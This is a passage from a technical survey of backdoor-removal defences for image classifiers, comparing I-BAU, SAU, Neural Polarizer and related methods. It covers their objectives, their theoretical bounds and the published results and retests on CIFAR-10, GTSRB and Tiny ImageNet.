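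Now suppose the ball has radius 1.5. The search then finds the true worst case, which is on the edge of the ball and stays there when θ changes slightly. The correct gradient is 1.5, but the formula still adds 0.5 because it has no term for the edge.

In practice the defender never builds the full matrices. For a CIFAR-10 image and ResNet-18, a common network with 11.7 million parameters, ∇²_δθH would have about 36 billion entries. An iterative solver starts with a guess for the vector v that satisfies ∇²_δδH v = ∇_δH and improves it step by step. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which automatic differentiation computes without building the Hessian. Zeng and colleagues stop after five steps. Differentiating once more then turns v into the correction to the parameter gradient. Memory use does not grow with the number of search steps.

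One round of I-BAU therefore runs as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the average loss, and shrink the perturbation back to the ball's edge whenever it leaves the ball.
3. Compute the direct gradient and the correction.
4. Move the parameters a step against the sum.

### What the theorems assume

Zeng and colleagues bound the error of the corrected gradient. They assume the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the perturbation, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They also assume that its second derivatives change gradually and that the search converges to a unique solution. Each search step then multiplies one part of the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. After 20 steps, about 2% of that part remains if κ is 10, and 67% if κ is 100.

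I-BAU searches for a maximum, so the argument requires a loss that curves downwards in every direction. Strong convexity is the natural condition for a search that descends to a minimum. A loss that curves upwards everywhere has its maximum on the edge of the ball, where the gradient is not zero and the implicit function theorem does not apply in the form above.

Even a linear classifier does not meet this condition. Its cross-entropy loss is convex in the input, but with ten classes it curves in at most nine of the 3,072 input directions, so its Hessian is not invertible either. A neural network's loss can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and ReLU units add kinks where second derivatives do not exist. Zeng and colleagues used smoother ELU units in their main network, which removes some of the kinks but not the mixed curvature. Support for the correction in neural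 networks therefore comes from experiments.

They also ask whether a repair on a few thousand images protects images outside that set. For linear models with weights of limited size, they show that the error rate on new images carrying the perturbation is at most the rate of errors and near-errors on the repair set, plus two terms. The first term grows with the size of the weights, the images and the perturbation. The second depends only on the number of clean images and the desired confidence. Quadrupling the number of images halves both terms. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 5 percentage points for 5,000 images and 37 for 100, so the bound is weak for very small repair sets.

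The comparable bound for per-input perturbations has an extra factor of √d in its first allowance, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 55. A shared perturbation can't be tailored to each image, so resistance to it should carry over to new images more easily. Zeng and colleagues extend the analysis to neural networks by treating the shared perturbation as additional parameters of the first layer. When they repaired a poisoned ResNet-18 with 500 clean images, the gap between its error on those images and on test images was 1.67 percentage points. With 5,000 clean images, the gap was 0.35 points.

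### The original experiments

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They gave each defence 5,000 clean images from the test set and evaluated it on the rest. The seven triggers were a white square, a blended Hello Kitty picture, two faint patterns, a smooth low-frequency pattern, and a square and a watermark that were both optimised by the attacker. For the main results, the search used an L2 ball of radius 10, not an L-infinity ball.

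On CIFAR-10, each of the seven attacks had an ASR above 98% before the repair. I-BAU reduced it to between 3.42% and 18.30%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points from about 85%. Random guessing among ten classes would give an ASR near 10%. Neural Cleanse did better than I-BAU on the white square, with an ASR of 8.76% against 12.30%, but left 33.96% on the blended picture and 46.88% on the smooth pattern. In the all-to-all attack, Neural Cleanse only reduced the ASR from 85.02% to 82.88%. I-BAU reduced it to 10.46% but lost six percentage points of accuracy.

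These CIFAR-10 results depend on when the repair stopped. Zeng and colleagues recorded I-BAU's ASR when its clean accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing defence. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender who uses only I-BAU has no such benchmark for deciding when to stop. On GTSRB they ran a fixed 100 rounds, after which the ASR was between 0.22% and 5.11% for the seven triggers and clean accuracy had risen slightly in every case.

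The seven-trigger attack was harder to remove on CIFAR-10. I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds to cut the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, and accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the poisoned model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, did about as well, with an average ASR of 10.93% and accuracy of 77.38%. On GTSRB, I-BAU reduced the average ASR to 4.18% and kept accuracy at 99.09%, whereas distillation left the model with only 10.83% accuracy. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to distillation's data preparation, which flips images at random and so changes the meaning of some traffic signs.

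With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the watermark trigger's ASR from 99.96% to 4.00%, although accuracy fell by eight points to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.92%. However, the watermark is a favourable trigger for I-BAU, because it is one of the two optimised triggers, and Zeng and colleagues observed that I-BAU finds these more easily than the others. They also used the watermark when they varied the poisoning rate, and at a rate of 0.5% I-BAU reduced the ASR to 13.08%.

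I-BAU is much faster than Neural Cleanse, which runs a separate search for every label. I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on GTSRB to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%. Neural Cleanse took 385 and 1,865 seconds, respectively.

The repair also appears to restore the model's normal processing of triggered images. Before the repair, images with the white square formed a separate group in the network's final features. After one round, they lay among clean images of their true classes.

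### Replacing the L2 ball with an L-infinity ball

Zeng and colleagues describe the extension to other norms as straightforward, which is true for the search. When a perturbation is too long, an L2 search scales it down as a whole, which keeps its values in proportion, while an L-infinity search clips each value separately. With a radius of 0.25, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.15, 0.2) in the L2 ball and (0.25, 0.25) in the L-infinity ball. The defender would normally also replace the gradient step with a signed step.

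The correction needs more care because signed steps tend to push most values of the perturbation to +ε or −ε, and a small change in the parameters usually leaves them there, as in the one-dimensional example with the edge at 1.5. Those values should contribute nothing to the correction, so a faithful L-infinity version would solve the linear system only for the values strictly inside the limits. If there are none, the correction disappears and the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training with a shared perturbation. At the edge of an L2 ball, the worst perturbation can still rotate as the parameters change, so some correction remains. The implicit correction that gives I-BAU its name would therefore probably matter less in an L-infinity ball.

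L2 and L-infinity radii also measure different things. For CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every value by ε has an L2 norm of about 55ε. The L2 ball of radius 10 therefore contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 0.18, as well as small high-contrast patches that the L-infinity ball excludes. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the largest possible L2 norm is only 1.74. The bound for linear models uses the perturbation's L2 norm, so the same conversion brings back the factor of √d.

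Zeng and colleagues recommend that defenders choose a large radius. They varied the L2 radius on GTSRB with a watermark trigger whose norm was 8.74, and radii above that value gave low attack success rates with little loss of clean accuracy.

Some runs dropped the L2 limit and only kept the perturbation's values between 0 and 1. This is the closest the experiments came to an L-infinity ball, but it lets a value change by up to five times as much as a radius of 0.2 does. Here I-BAU reduced the ASR of WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, from 99.62% to 10.80%, and that of an attack that generates a different trigger for each image from 99.20% to 9.58%. Neither trigger is a fixed pattern added to every input, so I-BAU can work outside the conditions of its formula. These results don't show how well it would work at a radius of 8/255.

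### Later retests

Other groups have since run I-BAU as a baseline for their own defences, with less consistent results. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) mostly used a poisoning rate of 1%, compared with the original 20%. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on a ResNet-18 and gave each defence 5% of the clean training data. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results for five attacks. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, followed by the ASR after the repair in per cent.

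| Attack | Zeng and colleagues | *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* | Zhu, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | −1.59 / 12.30 | −2.78 / 1.81 | −0.14 / 1.50 |
| Blended picture | −2.52 / 12.96 | −11.52 / 2.31 | −1.02 / 46.40 |
| WaNet (warp) | −1.50 / 10.80 | +0.92 / 1.30 | −4.82 / 2.80 |
| Different trigger per image | −0.82 / 9.58 | +0.99 / 10.23 | −3.78 / 4.30 |
| SIG (clean-label wave pattern) | not tested | −3.67 / 18.03 | −3.00 / 93.62 |

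I-BAU removed the patch, the warp and the per-image triggers in all three sets of experiments. In one of the two retests on the blended picture, it removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 11.52 points. In the other, it kept the accuracy but left an ASR of 46.40%. The two groups may have stopped at different points of the same trade-off.

The largest loss of accuracy in the 2025 retest came with an attack called Trojan. I-BAU reduced the ASR from 100% to 10.42%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.00% to 63.85%, a loss few users would accept. Zeng and colleagues had found their Trojan triggers the easiest to remove, but the two papers cite different attacks under that name.

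Tuning may explain some of these differences. Zeng and colleagues generally used a learning rate of 0.1 but switched to 0.0001 for WaNet, and the example command in the official code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses 0.001. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and so must choose between learning rates that differ by up to a factor of 1,000 using only clean accuracy.

Some failures look more fundamental. On Tiny ImageNet, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* found that I-BAU left ASRs of 64% to 86% while lowering accuracy by about eight points. The paper attributes several defences' weak results on this dataset to the low poisoning rate. The rate can't be the whole explanation for I-BAU, which worked at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments, although only with the watermark. In a face-recognition model with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger,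 I-BAU reduced the ASR only from 86.19% to 82.87%. The sunglasses differ between photographs, so no single pixel pattern represents them all. With a tattoo that looked the same in every picture, the ASR fell from 72.10% to 23.64%.

Clean-label attacks were I-BAU's main weakness in the 2026 retest, where it left an ASR of 93.62% on SIG and 99.68% on Narcissus. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that these attacks entangle the trigger with the natural features of the target class, so the model cannot easily unlearn one without the other. In their view, a useful perturbation must activate the backdoor in the poisoned model but leave a clean model's prediction unchanged. I-BAU's search does not enforce this condition. The 2025 retest measured an ASR of 18.03% on SIG, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 result, so the attack's details probably matter too.

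Zhu, Wei and colleagues' table shows that I-BAU cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 13% for five of the eight attacks, although they conclude that it performs poorly against most attacks. The three failures raise its average ASR to 33.77%, and its clean accuracy averages 86.78%. Neural Cleanse, the older method, did slightly better, with an average ASR of 28.06% and clean accuracy of 89.17%, largely because it removed the blended trigger completely. All eight attacks had a single target label, as Neural Cleanse assumes.

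Changes in clean accuracy are also hard to interpret. *TARE* (2026) compares repaired models with twins that never saw poisoned data, and finds that the accuracy a repair appears to lose depends on how the poisoned model was originally trained. If the learning rate was never lowered towards the end of that training, the model starts below the accuracy it could have reached, and any fine-tuning raises it. Unrepaired twins in four of the test settings differed by up to 3.07 points, but after plain fine-tuning they all ended within 0.21 points of one another. On models trained without lowering the learning rate at the end, I-BAU appears to lose almost no clean accuracy.

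The WaNet row of the table may contain an example. In the 2025 retest, I-BAU raised clean accuracy from 89.98% to 90.90%, but plain fine-tuning of the same model reached 93.39%. Measured against fine-tuning, I-BAU lost about two and a half points of accuracy. It removed the backdoor far more thoroughly, leaving an ASR of 1.30%, compared with 18.37% after fine-tuning.

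## Which objective should the perturbation attack?

A repair such as I-BAU also has to remove weaknesses that no attacker planted. In July 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed a narrower search, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU). It keeps a copy of the poisoned model and looks for perturbations that make both the copy and the model under repair predict the same wrong class. The idea came from comparing how often the trigger succeeds with how often any allowed perturbation succeeds.

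### Why adversarial risk limits backdoor risk

Let f_θ(x) be the class that a model with parameters θ predicts for image x. Let t be the target label and T(x) the image with the trigger added. For the m clean images whose true class is not t, Wei and colleagues define

$$R_{bd}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(T(x_i))=t\big],\qquad R_{adv}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]$$

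The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The backdoor risk R_bd is the ASR on these images. The adversarial risk R_adv is the share of images that the model misclassifies under at least one perturbation in S.

The backdoor risk satisfies R_bd ≤ R_adv because every image that counts towards R_bd also counts towards R_adv. Suppose the trigger makes the model assign image xᵢ to the target class t, which is wrong for this image. The change the trigger makes, δ = T(xᵢ) − xᵢ, lies in S by assumption and causes a misclassification, so the image counts towards R_adv.

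The proof does not require δ to be the same for every image, so it covers warps and triggers that differ from image to image, as long as each change stays within S. If the trigger adds one fixed pattern, the universal worst case lies between the two risks and gives a tighter bound.

### A gap of 96 points

The limit is valid but can be very loose. The 96-point gap on Tiny ImageNet arose when Wei and colleagues used 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training to repair a model with a blended-picture backdoor. Both risks must lie between 0% and 100%, so the adversarial risk was at least 96% and the backdoor risk at most 4%.

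The backdoor was nearly gone, but the quantity that training was meant to lower was still close to its maximum. Clean accuracy dropped considerably, and the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated during the repair. The large radius makes this worse because a ball of radius 0.2 is big enough to contain many triggers, but few models can resist all the other perturbations it contains.

### Perturbations that fool both models

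Wei and colleagues tighten the limit by using the original poisoned model's response to each perturbation, which I-BAU does not use. Suppose the target label is "airplane" and a perturbation makes the model under repair misclassify a horse. The table shows three possible cases.

| Poisoned model's answer | Repaired model's answer | Could the perturbation be a trigger that still works? |
|---|---|---|
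| airplane | airplane | Yes |
| horse | deer | No, because the trigger fooled the poisoned model |
| airplane | deer | No, because the repaired model no longer gives the target label |

If a trigger works on both the poisoned model and the repaired one, both models classify the triggered image as the target class, such as "airplane". Wei and colleagues call a perturbed image a shared adversarial example if both models assign it to the same wrong class. If the defender removes all of these, the trigger can no longer work on images where it worked before.

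The argument fails for images on which the trigger never worked in the poisoned model, because repairing the model could make the trigger work on them. For those images, Wei and colleagues keep the ordinary adversarial risk. The combined risk is at least the backdoor risk and at most the full adversarial risk.

A defender cannot tell which images those are, so SAU simply applies the shared condition to every clean image:

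$$R_{share}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)=f_{\theta_0}(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]$$

Here θ₀ denotes the fixed parameters of the poisoned model. On images outside the target class, this simplification can understate the backdoor risk by at most the original attack's failure rate. If the trigger worked on 97% of these images before the repair, the risk is understated by at most 3 percentage points.

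Some perturbations that meet the shared condition still have nothing to do with the backdoor. For example, a perturbation that makes both models mistake a horse for a deer counts as shared, even if the backdoor's target label is "airplane". This will happen often, since the repaired model starts as a copy of the poisoned one and inherits its ordinary weaknesses. Wei and colleagues prove that a defender who knows the target label can get a tighter limit by counting only shared perturbations that lead to that label.

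### The two objectives of SAU

Gradients cannot optimise a count of errors, so SAU replaces the count with smooth losses. Write p_θ for the list of class probabilities that the repaired model gives to the perturbed image x + δ, p_θ₀ for the poisoned model's list, and CE for cross-entropy. The inner search maximises

$$0.01\cdot\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta,y)+\mathrm{CE}(p_{\theta_0},y)\big]\;-\;\mathrm{JS}(p_\theta,p_{\theta_0})$$

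The cross-entropy terms reward a perturbation for fooling both models. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. It is 0 when the lists are identical and about 0.69 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. Subtracting it favours perturbations that make the two models' outputs similar.

The weights strongly favour agreement. If both models give the correct class a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy term adds only 0.046 to the objective, far less than a complete disagreement would subtract. At the start of the repair, however, the two models are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are zero for every perturbation. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the small weight on the cross-entropy makes no difference, and the search is the same as an ordinary untargeted attack on the poisoned model. The agreement term starts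 to affect the search once the models differ.

The outer step then updates the repaired model to lower

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x),y\big)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[\tilde y\neq y]\,\log\big(1-p_{\theta,\tilde y}(x+\delta)\big)$$

The cross-entropy here is computed on the clean image and preserves clean accuracy. In the other term, ỹ is the class the poisoned model predicts for the perturbed image, and p_θ,ỹ is the probability the repaired model assigns to that class. If the poisoned model predicts "airplane" for a perturbed image of a horse and the repaired model assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.9, the term is 2.3. If that probability falls to 0.1, the term falls to about 0.1, whether the remaining probability is on "horse" or "deer". If the poisoned model still predicts "horse", the term is zero and the perturbation has no effect on the update.

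Ordinary adversarial training requires the correct answer under every perturbation. SAU's outer objective requires only an answer that differs from the poisoned model's mistake, which is much easier to achieve within a large ball. SAU also treats the perturbation as fixed during the update, without the correction that I-BAU adds.

### SAU against I-BAU

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on seven attacks with a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave every defence clean images equal to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The search used five PGD steps in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.2. The step size was also 0.2, so a single step moves a colour value from its original level to the edge of the ball. Each step needs a gradient through both models, so it takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary PGD step.

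The table gives percentages averaged over the attacks. The clean-label attack SIG appears only in the CIFAR-10 rows, because in the other datasets one class has too few images for a 10% poisoning rate. PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19 are standard networks.

| Dataset and network | ASR before repair | ASR after I-BAU | ASR after SAU | Recovered accuracy, I-BAU | Recovered accuracy, SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
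| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 96.91 | 15.32 | 2.51 | 65.82 | 79.69 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 94.88 | 44.48 | 3.92 | 43.75 | 49.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 99.06 | 84.18 | 14.62 | 9.28 | 33.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 98.44 | 88.49 | 4.22 | 5.16 | 17.48 |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | 90.89 | 17.85 | 0.71 | 63.78 | 63.33 |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 87.31 | 3.42 | 2.53 | 58.21 | 39.85 |

SAU left a lower average ASR than I-BAU in all six settings, and their average clean accuracy never differed by more than two percentage points. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, average clean accuracy was 91.04% before the repair, 90.41% after SAU and 88.87% after I-BAU.

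I-BAU's average of 15.32% is high largely because of one attack, Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. I-BAU left it with an ASR of 63.36%. Without that attack, I-BAU's average would be 7.3%, compared with 2.7% for SAU. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested I-BAU against the same attack on another poisoned model, and the ASR fell to 0.02%. A later paper, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), ran both methods and found the opposite order, with 0.02% for I-BAU and 10.67% for SAU. In that paper, SAU also cut clean accuracy from 93.01% to 72.68% while removing a low-frequency trigger, a loss that the original experiments did not show. Wei co-authored all three papers, so the conflicting results come from overlapping teams.

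The case for SAU is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where its advantage doesn't come from a single attack. With PreAct-ResNet18, the ASR after I-BAU was still at least 56% on all six attacks. SAU reduced it to below 1% on five of them and failed only on WaNet, whose warp exceeded the radius.

The exact shape and size of the ball made little difference on CIFAR-10. Halving the L-infinity radius to 0.1 gave an average ASR of 2.55%, and using an L2 ball of radius 5 gave 2.40%. The blended trigger had a strength of 0.2, so it would normally lie outside the smaller L-infinity ball, and the proof would not cover it. SAU still reduced its ASR to 6.06%, about the same as with the larger ball, so the defence's success in practice does not depend entirely on the proof.

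The lenient outer objective lowers the recovered accuracy. After SAU repaired the VGG19 model with a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the ASR was only 0.08%, but the model classified just 32.77% of the triggered images correctly. It put the other two thirds into wrong classes that the attacker had not chosen. I-BAU left an ASR of 25.72% on the same model but recovered 63.24% of the images. For a traffic-sign classifier, a sticker that causes an unpredictable error may be almost as dangerous as one that causes the intended error.

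### Which half does the work?

SAU changes both the search and the model update. To separate their effects, Wei and colleagues replaced each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. They ran each combination five times for 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet. The clean accuracy in the table is the average over three attacks, and all figures are percentages.

| Search | Model update | Clean accuracy | ASR, patch | ASR, blended | ASR, low-frequency |
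|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | SAU | 51.1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| SAU | ordinary | 37.4 | 0.30 | 1.77 | 0.17 |
| ordinary | SAU | 52.9 | 28.57 | 69.22 | 68.65 |
| ordinary | ordinary | 46.6 | 2.48 | 38.03 | 13.68 |

Replacing SAU's search raised the average ASR from 0.3% to 55%. Replacing its update hardly affected the ASR but lowered clean accuracy by almost 14 points. The search for shared perturbations therefore removes the backdoor, and the lenient update limits the loss of clean accuracy.

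SAU's search and update only work well together. Combining the ordinary search with SAU's update removed the backdoor less well than ordinary adversarial training did. The formulas suggest that this is because the ordinary search attacks only the repaired model. As that model diverges from the poisoned one, the search should increasingly find perturbations that the poisoned model classifies correctly. SAU's update term is zero for those perturbations, so the repaired model learns nothing from them.

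### Untargeted perturbations that reach the target anyway

Ordinary untargeted perturbations can do better than this ablation suggests. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) perturbed images without aiming at any label and recorded how the models classified them. A clean CIFAR-10 model spread the perturbed images evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 11% in each. Backdoored models assigned at least 40% of them to the attacker's target class.

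The perturbed images also resembled triggered ones in the network's internal features. In the last convolutional layer, an image's features under a WaNet trigger were on average 48.13 away from its features under an adversarial perturbation from a clean model, and 15.85 away if the perturbation came from the backdoored model. For the blended trigger, the average distances were 124.22 and 75.09.

Mu and colleagues support this with a theorem about linear classifiers, which gives a lower limit on how much of the perturbation points in the trigger's direction. Even when the classifier separates the clean classes by a very wide margin, the limit only approaches 0.38 of the perturbation's length, which allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between perturbation and trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the two are very similar. Still, 0.38 is far more than chance, since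 a random direction among CIFAR-10's 3,072 values would typically give about 0.02.

Progressive Backdoor Erasing repairs a poisoned model by fine-tuning it on untargeted adversarial examples with their correct labels, then fine-tuning it again on the clean images to restore accuracy. With clean data amounting to 5% of the training set, it reduced the attack success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 99% or more to between 0.46% and 1.39%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.64 percentage points.

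The method can also work without a clean dataset if the defender has the poisoned training data. It repairs the model using a random sample of that data, then compares the repaired and original models' outputs on every training image. Images whose outputs hardly changed are probably clean, so the next round uses those. On CIFAR-10, the final ASR was below 2% for four attacks but 11.30% for the patch. Mu and colleagues explain that the filter misses some poisoned images, and a few are enough to teach a model the patch.

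These results look better than those of ordinary adversarial training in SAU's ablation, but Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack cannot do. The extra round of clean fine-tuning may also explain part of the difference in accuracy. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts from the same untargeted attack on a backdoored model but also aims for robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

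### Guessing the target label

The Neural Polarizer defence aims its perturbations at a specific wrong label. The defender leaves the poisoned model's weights unchanged and trains only one extra linear layer, inserted late in the network, to filter out the trigger's features and let the others through. In a PreAct-ResNet18, this layer has roughly 260,000 weights, about 2% of the network.

For each clean image, the defence takes the wrong class with the highest score as its guess y′ at the target label. The search then looks for the perturbation that makes the model most confident in y′, within an L2 ball of radius 3 on CIFAR-10. The extra layer learns by lowering

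$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)-0.4\log(1-p_{y'})-0.4\Big[\log p_y+\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k\big)\Big]$$

where p_k is the probability of class k on the perturbed image. The terms keep clean images correct, push the perturbed image away from the guessed label, and pull it back to its true class. Unlike SAU's update, this objective does ask for the correct answer on perturbed images.

Zhu and colleagues compared this targeted search with two untargeted ones, keeping the extra layer the same. The results below are averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10.

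| Search | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted at the guessed label, per image | 90.8% | 2.0% |
| Untargeted, per image | 91.8% | 8.3% |
| Untargeted, one shared perturbation | 84.6% | 30.5% |

The shared perturbation left an ASR of 0.10% on the patch trigger but 75.42% on the low-frequency trigger. When the defence had the true target label, however, shared perturbations did about as well as per-image ones, leaving an average ASR of 1.0% over eight attacks compared with 1.2%. The shared perturbation did better on the blended trigger, and the per-image ones on a trigger that differs from image to image.

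The guess is cruder than these results suggest, because the runner-up class for a clean horse photograph is probably "deer", whatever target the attacker has chosen. Even so, knowing the attacker's true target lowered the average ASR by less than a percentage point. Most of that reduction came from the Trojan attack, where the ASR fell from 6.51% with the guess to almost zero with the true target.

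Training so few weights helps most when clean data are scarce. With only 50 clean images, the Neural Polarizer kept 86.91% clean accuracy on a model with a patch backdoor, with an ASR of 0.20%. In Wei and colleagues' own test with 50 images, SAU reduced the patch's ASR to 1.41%, but clean accuracy fell to 67.86%. The two tests used different poisoned models, but that alone doesn't explain a 19-point gap in clean accuracy.

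The choice of clean data also affects how much accuracy a defence preserves. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested SAU, the Neural Polarizer and five other defences with several kinds of images: the model's own training images, unseen images from the same source, brightened images, synthetic images and photographs from another collection. All the defences preserved clean accuracy best with images the model had seen in training. Methods that fine-tune the whole network, such as SAU, often lost notable accuracy when given unfamiliar images, while the Neural Polarizer was slightly less sensitive.

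### Covering every label

Guessing the target label also worked poorly against the Trojan attack. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* trained the extra layer against this attack with four kinds of perturbation. Training with perturbations aimed at the attacker's actual target label lowered the ASR steadily and hardly changed clean accuracy. Aiming them at a wrong label left the backdoor in place. With random labels or an untargeted search, the ASR swung up and down during training, so the result depended on when the defender stopped.

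The defender does not know the attacker's target class during the repair, but the poisoned model outputs it whenever an attack succeeds. Zhu and colleagues use this to avoid guessing the target. In the simplest version of their 2025 method, they train a separate filter layer for each class against perturbations aimed at that class. In use, the system first runs the image through the unfiltered poisoned model. If the model predicts "airplane", the system runs the image again through the filter trained against perturbations towards "airplane". If a trigger makes the poisoned model classify a horse as an airplane, the image therefore always goes through the right filter.

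Each prediction now needs two passes through the network, and a model with 200 classes needs 200 filters. Two other versions replace the separate filters with a single layer that also takes the predicted class as input. The better one reduced the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.46%, with 91.84% clean accuracy. With 50 clean images, the averages were 3.46% and 88.88%.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the risk this method minimises is an upper bound on the backdoor risk, assuming that the trigger lies in the ball and always worked on the poisoned model. Under these assumptions, their bound equals one in Wei and colleagues' appendix, which is the share of images that some allowed perturbation can push to the target label. Wei and colleagues also show there that requiring the poisoned model to make the same mistake tightens the bound, so a defender could in principle combine SAU's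 search with a filter for each class.

*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the poisoned training images. It searches for a perturbation that raises the loss on the image's label in the dataset, such as "airplane" for a poisoned image of a horse. The trigger ties the image strongly to that label, so the search typically needs more steps to change the model's prediction than it does for a clean image. When the prediction changes, it changes to the true class in at least 40% of cases. The defence uses the number of steps to pick out suspicious images, relabels them with the classes the search found, and retrains the model. Many of the new labels may be wrong, but they are no longer all the attacker's target class.

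In their 2026 retest of I-BAU, Zhu, Wei and colleagues required that a perturbation leave a clean model's answer unchanged. This condition would exclude the ordinary mistakes that SAU's shared condition allows. But a defender who has only a poisoned model and a few clean images has no clean model for comparison, and must find a substitute.

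## Can adversarial training stop a model from learning a trigger in poisoned data?

The repairs described so far start from a finished model and usually need some clean images. A developer who collects training images from the web may have only a partly poisoned dataset, but can train adversarially from the start. The developer doesn't know which labels are false, so the search for adversarial changes raises the loss on each image's given label. If an image of a horse has a red square and the label "airplane", the search changes the image to make the model less confident in "airplane", often by weakening the red square.

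Early experiments with adversarial training had conflicting results. In 2020, one group found that it made backdoors succeed more often, but in 2021 another found that it removed them almost completely. The strength of the trigger relative to the radius of the ball explains much of the conflict.

### How one perturbation can hide a trigger or promote it

Suppose a trigger raises a certain pixel from 0.50 to 0.54, and the radius is 0.03. The search can raise the pixel in a clean image to 0.52 and lower it in a poisoned image to 0.52. The model then trains on the same value with the true label in one case and the attacker's label in the other, so the pixel no longer helps it to predict the label. This works as long as the trigger changes the pixel by at most twice the radius, so a trigger can lie outside the ball and still be too faint for the model to learn.

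If the trigger raises the pixel from 0.50 to 1.00, the search can only move the two values to 0.53 and 0.97, so the pixel remains almost as informative as before.

Adversarial training can make faint natural features useless for the same reason. A texture that helps to tell horses from deer, for example, may differ by only 0.04 between them. Losing such features is one reason why adversarially trained models have lower clean accuracy, and it leaves the model with fewer features to learn instead of a strong trigger.

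The loss of natural features that compete with the trigger matters most in clean-label attacks, where all the poisoned images really belong to the target class. A normally trained model can predict their labels from natural features and largely ignore the trigger. Adversarial training removes many of those features, which makes the trigger more useful for predicting the label. When the labels are false, the natural features of the poisoned images don't match their labels, so even a normally trained model has to use the trigger to fit them.

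A real network combines thousands of pixels, so twice the radius is a rule of thumb and not a sharp limit.

### Evidence for a trade-off

Weng, Lee and Wu (*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, 2020) trained pairs of identical networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with PGD. They pasted a small sticker into the bottom-right corner of some images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. They report a poisoning rate of 5%. On ImageNet, this must mean 5% of the target class, because each of the 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images. It may mean the same on the other datasets.

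PGD training raised the ASR from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. It also raised the ASR of much weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel sticker, and from 15.2% to 88.9% when the poisoning rate was cut to 1%. The single-pixel result is consistent with how the L-infinity radius is measured, because one bright pixel exceeds it as easily as a larger sticker does.

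Weng and colleagues also trained networks with interval bound propagation, which minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on a perturbation found by PGD. On MNIST, this raised the ASR from 36.3% to 92.4%, so a poor search by PGD does not explain the earlier result.

To explain the trade-off, Weng and colleagues compared which pixels most influenced the two ImageNet networks. The adversarially trained network relied more on shapes that people would also recognise. They argue that a sticker is also a robust feature and is strongly linked to the target label, so the network learns it readily.

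Another of their results suggests that adversarial robustness does not fully explain how vulnerable a network is to the sticker. Adding layers that remove noise from the internal features of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network raised the ASR from 64.1% to 99.6%, although the network's accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%.

### The opposite result on the same digits

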